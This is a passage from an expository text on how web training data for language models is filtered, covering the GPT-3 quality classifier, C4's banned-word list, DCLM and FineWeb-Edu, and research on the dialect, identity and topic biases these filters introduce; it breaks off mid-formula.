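A classifier that works by counting words may also favour some people's writing over others'. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. Their positive examples were 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3 (a large collection of e-books). Their negative examples were 240 million words from a September 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The rebuilt classifier classified 91.7% of the test documents correctly.

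The researchers needed one kind of writing by people from many places, so they chose articles from the websites of US high-school newspapers. They could use each school's address to match its articles with census data about the area. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 from 1,410 schools, with every state represented.

Subject and style made a large difference to the score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" subtracted 5. A student who wrote about a family dinner in the first person was therefore at a disadvantage, however good the writing was.

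Gururangan and colleagues then compared the average scores of 968 schools. Scores were higher in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. They were lower in counties that voted more heavily Republican in 2016 (a correlation of −0.33), though rural counties also tend to vote Republican. Because these factors are correlated, the researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of several of them while holding the others constant.

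| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree in the area | 1 point |
| 14 percentage points more of the county's population in urban areas | 1 point |
| Homes worth twice as much | 1 point |
| Four times as many students | 1 point |
| Public instead of private | 1.5 points |

Each effect is small, and together they explain only 14% of the variation between schools, but they can add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between a school in a fully urban county where 80% of adults have degrees and one in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. If the urban school's typical article scored 0.35 and the rural school's scored 0.23, OpenAI's random rule would keep the first article with a probability of 1.1% and the second with 0.6%. The filter would discard nearly everything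 from both schools, but the urban school's article would be almost twice as likely to stay. This is an illustration, since the researchers measured scores and did not apply the random rule.

They also checked the scores against three human standards of good writing, starting with factual accuracy. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so many articles, a large difference would almost certainly have shown up. So the filter could not reliably remove false news that imitates the style of real news.

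Exam essays gave a similar result. Across 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, the filter's scores were only weakly related to the examiners' marks (a correlation of 0.12). The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored much higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel essays tended to draw on personal experience.

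To test for literary merit, the researchers used the filter to score books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Non-fiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than a collection of self-published novels. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that prize juries and examiners have their own biases, so disagreement with them does not prove the filter wrong, but it does show that the filter's definition of "quality" is much narrower than the usual one.

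The sample was not representative of US schools, because all the newspapers used the same website template and schools without the money or internet access for an online paper could not appear. The rebuilt filter also used substitutes for OpenAI's own WebText and books, so its individual scores would differ from the original filter's.

OpenAI could reply that it wanted text that trains a good model, and that school dance announcements do little to improve one. The study does not test this claim, because the researchers did not train any models. It is strong evidence about which pages a filter of this design would keep, but not about what a model loses when the other pages are left out.

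### American values in GPT-3's summaries

Outsiders could not see GPT-3's filtered training text, but they could use the finished model. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GPT-3 preserved a text's values when summarising it. The seven researchers had ties to more than ten countries, and each chose some texts from cultures they knew. Most of the texts were political, and many expressed views that conflict with common American ones. The researchers had GPT-3 summarise each text three to five times, sometimes in words suited to a seven-year-old, and noted when a summary changed the original's values.

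When GPT-3 summarised a section of Australia's firearms law, which puts public safety first, it produced warnings about lost freedom. It turned a 2015 speech by Angela Merkel in favour of admitting refugees into a case for limiting immigration. The researchers also report that an official French text on secularism came out as hostile to Muslims and to freedom. In almost every set of runs, at least one summary changed the values of the original text, often towards views common in US surveys. The shift was often smaller when the text's author was American.

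There were exceptions. GPT-3 preserved the message of a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement, and mostly repeated the text of an Indigenous manifesto from Colombia. It did best on a UNESCO text about AI and the climate. It failed completely on a speech by Malcolm X, although he was American.

The study is a collection of examples and cannot show how common such changes are. The researchers chose the texts, ran each only a few times and judged the results themselves. Their survey comparisons are sometimes weak. As evidence that a view of immigration is American, they cite a survey in which only 32% of US respondents thought that immigration increases unemployment. Some of the errors may reflect poor summarising more than particular values. For instance, the model had great difficulty with Lithuanian and made serious mistakes about Lithuania's history.

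Johnson and colleagues also mention a test with a clearer design, in which Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete a text 100 times. GPT-3 associated the word "Muslims" with violence in 66% of cases, compared with about 15% for "Christians". Counting many completions for two matched words gives much firmer evidence of a bias than a few summaries can, but it does not show where in the training process the bias came from.

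Johnson and colleagues attribute the changed values to GPT-3's mostly English and American training data. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) discusses this finding and calls the "American accent" "the model's normative centre of gravity". It also links the accent to the training data in general, so it doesn't show how much the quality filter contributed.

The filter probably does explain much of the dominance of English. Johnson and colleagues report that English made up 44.9% of Common Crawl in 2021 but over 93% of GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues describe no separate language filter for the Common Crawl text, but the filter's positive examples included WebText and Wikipedia text in English. A page in Hindi shares few words with those examples and would score low. Non-English text was at most 7% of GPT-3's whole training mix. Even if all of it came from Common Crawl, it would be only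 12% of the Common Crawl part, so at least 88% of that part must have been English. The comparison with the 2021 figure is rough because one percentage may count pages and the other words, but the increase is far too large to be explained by that difference.

The filter is much harder to blame for GPT-3's apparent views on guns or immigration. English pages are not necessarily American, and the two largest sources in OpenWebText are British. Common Crawl's English pages may also have leaned towards American opinions before OpenAI filtered them. Johnson and colleagues tested only the finished GPT-3, so their results can't separate these two causes. To do that, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered English pages, and compare their summaries.

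### Why other builders copied the method

The rule also had advantages. It took little effort, because the votes already existed and a simple classifier could extend them to billions of pages. It drew on the judgement of many people, even if they were not a representative group. Unlike Trinh and Le's method, it did not depend on a particular test.

GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without any training on those datasets. The exception was a collection of single sentences in shuffled order, so a model could not use context from earlier sentences. However, GPT-2 was also more than ten times as large as OpenAI's previous model. Radford and colleagues did not publish a comparison with the same model trained on Common Crawl, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the choice of text.

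Other groups soon adopted the approach. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825-gigabyte English dataset from EleutherAI, an open research group. It combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions and computer code. The largest is a filtered set of Common Crawl pages, which makes up 18% of the training mix. The researchers filtered these pages by training a classifier to separate Common Crawl from a high-quality set, then applying OpenAI's random rule to the scores.

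Their only positive examples came from OpenWebText2, a newer collection of pages linked from Reddit up to April 2020. They also tried using the entire Pile but rejected that version for its "low sensitivity", which suggests that it was worse at picking out good pages. Reddit therefore had more influence on this filter than on GPT-3's, which also used Wikipedia and books. OpenWebText2 also supplies another 10% of the mix directly.

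The vote rule had also become slightly looser. OpenWebText2 added together the scores of all posts of the same link and required a total of 3, so three posts could be enough even if only the people who posted them had voted for them.

Gao and colleagues set α to 3 instead of 9, which makes the filter much more lenient. A page with a score of 0 has a 12.5% chance of staying, 64 times its chance in GPT-3's filter, and a page with a score of 0.5 has a 30% chance. The researchers published the share of their Common Crawl sample that each setting would keep:

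| α | Share of the sample kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 9 | 6% |

The dataset's builders chose a minimum score of 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed. Whether a page counted as good enough therefore depended partly on how much text they wanted, and a team that wanted less would have rejected more of the same pages.

Models trained on the Pile did better than models trained on raw Common Crawl on every part of the Pile. This result supports the dataset as a whole, including its papers, books and code, but does not isolate the effect of the Reddit-based filter. Later developers have compared classifiers more directly, and some still use text from Reddit as their example of good writing. However, filtering too strictly can make a model worse.

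## The banned-word list used to clean C4

Google made C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) by applying a few fixed rules to Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. One of these rules, the blocklist, deletes any page that contains even one banned word. This method was blunter than the filter used for GPT-3 a year later, which scored every page and chose partly at random which ones to keep.

Google built C4 to train T5, a model for tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) wrote that most of Common Crawl's extracted text was gibberish or boilerplate such as menus and error messages. They also wanted to remove text, including offensive language, that they thought unlikely to help with T5's tasks.

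### C4's rules, applied to one page

A town clerk's web page about getting married at the town hall might have a menu, a heading, opening hours, a button and ten sentences of advice, including "Couples of the same sex follow the same steps." The table lists C4's cleaning rules in the order Raffel and colleagues give them.

| Rule | Effect on the clerk's page |
|---|---|
| Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | Removes the menu, the heading and the opening hours |
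| Drop lines of fewer than three words and pages of fewer than five sentences | Removes "Book now!" but keeps the page |
| Delete any page that contains a word on the blocklist | Deletes the page because of the word "sex" |
| Drop any line that contains the word "Javascript" | Would remove "Please enable Javascript to book online." |
| Delete any page that contains "lorem ipsum", a designers' placeholder text | None |
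| Delete any page that contains a curly bracket, which usually means computer code | None |
| Keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once | Would remove the notice about fees if another town's page had the same one |
| Delete any page that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English | None |

If the clerk had written "two women or two men", the advice would have stayed in the dataset.

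In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released copies of C4 made with different sets of filters. The version filtered only for English has 1.1 billion documents. Applying every other rule except the blocklist leaves 395 million, and adding the blocklist leaves 365 million. The blocklist therefore removed about 30 million documents, or 7.6% of those that passed the other rules. It removed a larger share of the text, 21% (42 billion of 198 billion tokens), because the deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed.

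The rule itself favours short pages. If each word has a chance q of being on the list, a page of n words has a chance of

1 − (1 − q)^n

of containing at least one. Suppose q is 1 in 10,000. The rule would then delete 4% of 400-word pages, 13% of 1,400-word pages and 63% of 10,000-word pages, such as long court rulings. On real pages, banned words cluster around certain subjects, so the formula is only a rough guide. But the rule does treat one banned word in a long report exactly like fifty on a pornographic site.

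### Where the list came from

The list belonged to Shutterstock, a company that sells stock images. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock says it used the list to filter its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. It admits that the choice of words is subjective, and its test is "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It also invites the public to add words.

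A crude list does little harm when it only blocks search suggestions. Someone looking for pictures for a sex education class may get no suggestion after typing the first few letters, but can still type the rest. In C4, the same word removes the whole page from the training data. The original list is also no longer maintained, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that combines it with other lists.

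### Patents, military sites and American servers

The largest source of text in C4 is Google's patent website. More than a tenth of its patents in C4 come from offices that require applications in a language other than English, such as Japan's and China's. Google's site translates such patents by machine, but Dodge and colleagues call their figure an upper bound on machine-translated patents because some applicants supply their own translations. Many older patents were scanned from paper, and the software that converted them to text misspelled some words and dropped others. C4's rules, such as keeping only lines that end in punctuation, do little to remove these errors.

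The researchers also found 33.9 million tokens from US military sites and 1.2 million from the British armed forces and defence ministry. Their presence is surprising in a general English dataset, though together they make up only about 0.02% of the text.

In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, but had only 3.4% as many pages as the US. Nigeria had 0.03% as many, or about 27 pages. These figures probably understate both countries, because Indian and Nigerian publishers can rent servers in the US.

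### Which pages the list removed

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 documents removed by the blocklist into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but there were also clusters about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The clusters do not show how many of the documents were harmless, because nobody read them all.

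The researchers then looked at 22 groups of words for identities, such as "women", "Muslims" and "lesbians". For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between mentioning the identity and being removed:

PMI = log [P(mention and removed) / (P(mention) × P(removed))]

The value is zero if mentioning an identity is unrelated to a page's removal, and positive if pages that mention the identity are removed more often than average. Words for sexual orientations had the highest values. Dodge and colleagues published this ranking but no removal rates for these words. "Heterosexual" also ranked high, which suggests that the list filters out pages about sexuality in general. Pages about gay people are probably affected more overall because they name sexual orientation more often.

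Many of these pages were the kind Google wanted to remove. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample was so small that either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The best-known result concerns dialects. The researchers used a classifier built from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race. It estimates whether a text resembles the English of mostly Black, Hispanic or white areas. The blocklist removed very different shares of each group:

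| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

One reason is that some words on the list are ordinary or even friendly in one community and offensive in another. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed racial slur, which listeners find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

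### How much African American English is left

Four years later, Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) used the same classifier on 12 open training datasets. They found 447,032 documents in African American English in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. These counts imply that the list removed 37% of these documents, fairly close to the earlier 42%.

They also show that the list is not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. Without the list, the dialect would still make up only 0.11% of C4's documents, and several datasets contain far less.

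| Dataset | Documents classified as African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline are estimates from samples. FineWeb-Edu's share is tiny partly because its builders wanted only educational pages. A developer who downloads DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, the two ready-made datasets behind OPEN-1B, gets almost no African American English.

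The true shares may be even lower. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found features of African American English in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had rated 50% to 60% likely to be African American English, but in only 23% of those it had rated more than 90% likely. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. This also weakens the 42% figure, since some of the deleted pages counted as African American English may have been false matches like these.

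Even the genuine matches often poorly reflected how people speak. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier picked out shared at least eight consecutive tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The blocklist also changed which grammatical features of the dialect were common in the remaining text. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before the list was applied but much less prominent afterwards.

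Replacing the list with a newer filter may not help. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English. Most of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday conversation than lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online.

### Hateful and sexual text that gets through

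C4's list removed marriage advice, but Common Crawl also contains plenty of hateful text. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched for hate speech in a random 1% of the files from the late 2020 snapshot, a sample of 5.8 million pages after language filtering. A neural network called DELIMIT flagged 5.24% of the pages, a simpler classifier called HateSonar flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful terms flagged 6.38%. Because word lists produce many false alarms, they required at least three matches from the list to flag a page. Requiring only one would have raised the figure to 17.78%. A separate list of sexual terms matched 2.36% of the pages.

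Luccioni and Viviano then tested a common kind of filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A model trained on Wikipedia predicts Wikipedia-like pages well, so those pages get low scores. The researchers divided the pages into three equal groups by score.

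| Pages flagged for | Whole sample | Most like Wikipedia | Least like Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| At least 3 hateful terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| Hate speech, according to DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |
| Hate speech, according to HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |

A builder who kept only the most Wikipedia-like pages would remove nearly all the pages full of sexual terms but hardly reduce the share of hate speech, because a racist essay in fluent prose is easy for such a model to predict. The exact rates are uncertain, since the detectors were trained mainly on social media and forum posts and the researchers checked only a sample of the flagged text by hand. But none of the three detectors found much less hate speech in the most Wikipedia-like pages than in the sample as a whole.

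The study did not test C4's blocklist, so it cannot show what the list misses, but Deas and colleagues provide some evidence. Among the texts in African American English that remained in C4, their annotators judged 28.9% inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Many contained banned words with altered spellings or with asterisks in place of letters, which the list does not match. The percentages are rough because the annotators agreed little about what was inappropriate and no better than chance about stereotypes, but the finding about altered spellings does not depend on their judgements.

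Quality classifiers are no substitute either. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) rebuilt the kind of filter used for GPT-3, with Reddit-recommended pages as the examples of good text. It kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all the sentences tested.

### Mentions of transgender people in a 2026 audit

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared C4's list with three other filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They used sentences from about 100,000 English pages in an August 2024 snapshot. Of these sentences, 72,659 were flagged by at least one filter. Among the flagged sentences, they compared those that mention transgender people with those that mention cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth.

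| Filter | Transgender mentions flagged | Cisgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma dataset | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| List of slurs from Hatebase | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit forums | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only C4's list flagged transgender mentions more often. It also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men.

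The table's percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show that C4's list removes three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. Among all sentences, the list could even flag a smaller share of those about transgender people than of those about cisgender people. Suppose there were 10,000 sentences about each group. If the four filters together flagged 100 of the transgender sentences, and C4's list flagged 77 of those, its rate would be 77% in the table but only 0.8% among all transgender sentences. If the filters flagged 400 of the cisgender sentences and the list flagged 194 of those, the two rates would be 48.5% and 1.9%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the published percentages.

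Stranisci and Hardmeier had earlier measured how often mentions of named people would be removed, across all sampled sentences, flagged or not. C4's list would remove 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. Among people the researchers classed as post-colonial, by country of birth or ethnic minority, it would remove 1.6% of mentions of men and 3% of mentions of women. The list therefore removes mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but only a small share of either. Part of the difference comes from actual pornography, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The losses in C4 itself would be larger, because Google's rule deletes the whole page, not just the sentence.

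The 2026 audit also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a comment on a film character who seemed to be modelled on the late activist Sylvia Rivera.

The two students gave the same answer in 85% of cases, which is less impressive than it sounds. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

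κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, since both usually chose to keep a sentence. The 88.5% probably overstates how often the filters err in general, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and a filter is most likely to be wrong on those.

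The filters also missed things the students would have removed. All four let through an advertisement for sexual webcam shows, which therefore contained none of the words on C4's list.

### Why builders use word lists

The strongest practical argument for a list is speed. Checking billions of pages for a few hundred words takes very little computing power, while running a large model over every page takes a lot. In *Negative words can be harmful*, Zhou accepts that lists are convenient and scale easily to trillions of tokens, although they ignore context. Zhou still tells developers to stop using Shutterstock's list, calling it outdated, and recommends a newer one.

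A published list is also easy to inspect. The clerk can find out which word removed the marriage page, and Dodge and colleagues could measure the list's effects because Google had named it. Such disclosure has become unusual. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that most developers in recent years have not released their filtering scripts or the results. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, describes the rules and classifiers for removing harmful text only in general terms. Outsiders cannot check whether a secret classifier treats minorities better or worse than C4's list does.

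Fear of legal trouble or bad publicity may be another motive, but the evidence is indirect. NYU's *Banned* describes a list of 1,170 words that the programming assistant GitHub Copilot blocks. Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher who studied the list, thought the company was trying to avoid embarrassment and perhaps future regulation. But that list controls a product's use, not its training data. Raffel and colleagues mention no legal reason for theirs.

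### Does the missing text change the model?

The list had a clear effect on T5's vocabulary. Google chose the model's English tokens from the cleaned text of C4, where banned words never occur. Dodge and colleagues point out that T5 therefore has no token for "sex" and reads it as "s" followed by "ex". The filter changed how the model represents this word, but that doesn't show that the model's answers got worse.

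Raffel and colleagues tested their cleaning rules together. They trained one model on C4 and another on the same snapshot filtered only for English, and the second did worse on all seven measures. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 68.0 instead of 71.4. The result supports cleaning web text, but the improvement may have come entirely from removing menus, code and duplicates rather than from using the banned-word list. The tests also did not measure how well the models understood African American English or answered questions about sexual health.

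Dodge and colleagues looked for a link between C4's contents and a model's bias. They tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, on 294,000 questions that forced it to choose between two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This difference is consistent with the model's bias, but the researchers say they have not shown a causal link. The comparison also covers text that stayed in C4, so it doesn't show what the blocklist removed.

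More recent models still have trouble with African American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models the same mathematics, logic, planning and programming problems in that dialect and in standard American English. Every model family did worse on the African American English version, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yang did not test any blocklist, and the makers of these models may not have used C4's.

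Dialect spellings often break into more tokens, so Yang tested nine open models on the problems split into single letters. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way text is split into tokens is probably not the main cause. Yang also measured how a training step on each text would adjust a model's internal numbers. Two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, led to less similar adjustments than two unrelated texts in standard English. Standard text may therefore teach a model less about African American English than the two versions' shared meaning would suggest, which would make the pages a filter deletes harder to replace.

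## Strict filters compared with no filter at all

C4's word list removed about a fifth of the text that had passed Google's other rules. Some newer datasets leave out more than 98% of Common Crawl. Their builders rank pages with a classifier and keep only the highest-scoring ones, because models trained on them do better on standard tests. In 2026, however, three Stanford researchers found that, with enough computing power, models trained on unfiltered samples of the archive beat models trained on filtered text.

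### How DCLM and FineWeb-Edu choose pages

DCLM-Baseline started as all of Common Crawl up to the end of 2022, about 240 trillion tokens. Its builders applied RefinedWeb's heuristic filters and removed duplicates. They then scored the remaining documents with a quality classifier and kept the top 10%. That left 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original.

The classifier runs on fastText, a simple and very fast program that scores text using single words and pairs of neighbouring words. According to *DataComp-LM*, the builders trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random pages from their cleaned web text and half examples of good text. Some of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training AI assistants. The rest came from r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated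 things. The builders took each question's top answers by karma, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). A web page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer to a question. Reddit's voters still help to define good text, but now by approving explanations instead of links.

FineWeb-Edu's builders had Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They instructed it to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small model to imitate these grades, because it could process billions of pages with far less computation. They used it to grade all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

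To test the filter's effect, one model was trained on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On a set of school science questions, it scored 57% compared with 46%. It was also better at predicting Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. But the FineWeb model was generally better at predicting ordinary web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. FineWeb-Edu contains almost none of that dialect, so this is fairly direct evidence that text missing from a dataset affects the model.

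### The tests behind DCLM's classifier

To choose their classifier, DCLM's builders filtered the same cleaned web text in several ways and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on each result. The scores below are averages over 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

| How the builders selected pages | Score |
|---|---|
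| Cleaning rules only | 27.5 |
| The 20% of pages with the highest PageRank | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| A classifier based on a neural network's summary of each page | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| How often the right word is among a model's top guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

Selecting pages by PageRank produced a worse model than not selecting at all, which fits Ostendorff's finding that link rank is a poor guide to the pages builders want. FastText gave the best results, although it is one of the simplest methods. The builders lacked the resources to check how much scores vary between repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

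The choice of good examples mattered more than most choices of method. With a larger model of 6.9 billion parameters, the mix of OpenHermes and r/explainlikeimfive scored 41.0. A mix like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 scored 37.5, and Wikipedia alone scored 35.7. OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, came last with 34.7. The comparison doesn't show how much the Reddit answers contributed, because it tested them only in combination with the OpenHermes text.

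Strictness helped too. Keeping the top 15% of documents instead of 10% lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7.

These builders count a page as good if training on it raises a model's test scores. They found that human judgements of quality were of little use for choosing training text. They said their benchmark still needed to expand in fairness, safety and languages other than English.

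### Whose pages get through

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose pages such filters remove. They collected descriptions of website creators from 10.3 million sites, which often mention an occupation, an interest or a place, and ran ten quality and English-language filters over the sites. Some quality classifiers filtered largely by topic, and some language filters missed English pages from certain parts of the world. Filtering for "good English text" may therefore remove pages by English speakers whose names, places and phrases are rare in the language detector's training text.

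A preference for certain subjects can look like better quality if the benchmarks cover the same subjects. FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work showing that much of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from this match with the benchmarks.

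Godey and colleagues, mostly at the French research institute Inria, built a filter that selects English and French pages for clear, coherent and meaningful writing instead of educational value. Another language model judged their models' ordinary text to be better than that of comparable models, but their models did worse on benchmarks.

The researchers also found that quality classifiers tended to give very high scores to benchmark questions that had leaked onto the web, which makes sense because exam questions with answers look much like educational text. If a filter kept 10% of all pages but 80% of those with leaked questions, for example, leaked questions would become eight times as common in the filtered dataset. A model trained on it may then do well on a test partly because the answers were in its training data.

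There is good evidence that leaked benchmark questions do not explain DCLM's gains. Its builders removed the questions and answers that matched two benchmarks from the training data and trained the model again. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose from 77.9 to 78.4. They searched for the questions' own wording, so paraphrases could have stayed in, but the scores should have fallen if copied questions had been important.

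### Filtering too much

Gao (2021) found, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, that a stricter filter does not always give better data. Gao used the same random rule as GPT-3's builders, with a classifier that took OpenWebText2 as its example of good text. Gao varied the setting α to discard between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each result. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. On almost every task, the model trained on the most heavily filtered text was not the best.

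Gao trained every model on the same amount of filtered text, 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of text can't explain why the strict filters did worse. They must have changed the kind of text that remained. Gao tested this with a second classifier that picked out pages resembling books. The share of these pages stayed about the same until the filter discarded roughly 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier.

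Gao attributes the pattern to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. A moderate filter mostly removes rubbish, which looks nothing like a Reddit-approved page. A very strict one also removes decent pages, keeping those that most resemble the examples. DCLM used a different classifier and different examples, so its results don't contradict this. Gao did not expect the exact thresholds to carry over, so the point at which filtering starts to do harm has to be found separately for each filter.

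FineWeb's builders found a similar problem with deduplication. When they removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once, only 10% of one 2013 snapshot remained. Models trained on that 10% did worse than models trained on the removed 90%. The surviving pages contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately produced better models.

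### Training on the unfiltered archive

Strict filtering also reduces the supply of text. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. Training it on DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, would take more than five passes through the data, and the benefit of repetition starts to shrink after about four.

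In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) therefore asked which text gives the best model when computing power is not a constraint. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's unfiltered pool. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often going through the same text many times, and compared the best result from each dataset.

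On the smallest sample they tested five filters. English stop words are very common words such as "the" and "and".

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| At least two English stop words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Not too much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Probably in English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All of RefinedWeb's cleaning rules | 13% | 87 million |
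| The full DCLM-Baseline method | 2.1% | 14 million |

The researchers mainly measured loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token, on English text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written texts. For the smallest model, the four looser filters still gave lower loss than the unfiltered text after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes through the sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave lower loss than all five filters if training went on long enough. Larger models reached this point sooner. Three standard question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same trend, though the results were noisier.

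This result is surprising because the tests were in English and more than 70% of the unfiltered text had failed the English filter. The extra text still helped the models.

Unfiltered text still gave better results than DCLM-Baseline when the latter was increased from 14 million tokens, far too few for a large model, to 100 million, more than RefinedWeb's share. So the small token count alone doesn't explain the result. But a shortage of text is in one sense part of the finding, because filters help when a model has plenty of text and limited computing power, and hurt when it has run short of text.

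The amount of computing needed grows quickly with the size of the sample. With a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but it took about ten passes through the 10-billion-token one. That is 15 times as much text but 150 times as much training. To estimate the crossover for the whole 240-trillion-token pool, the researchers used the standard approximation

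C = 6 × N × M

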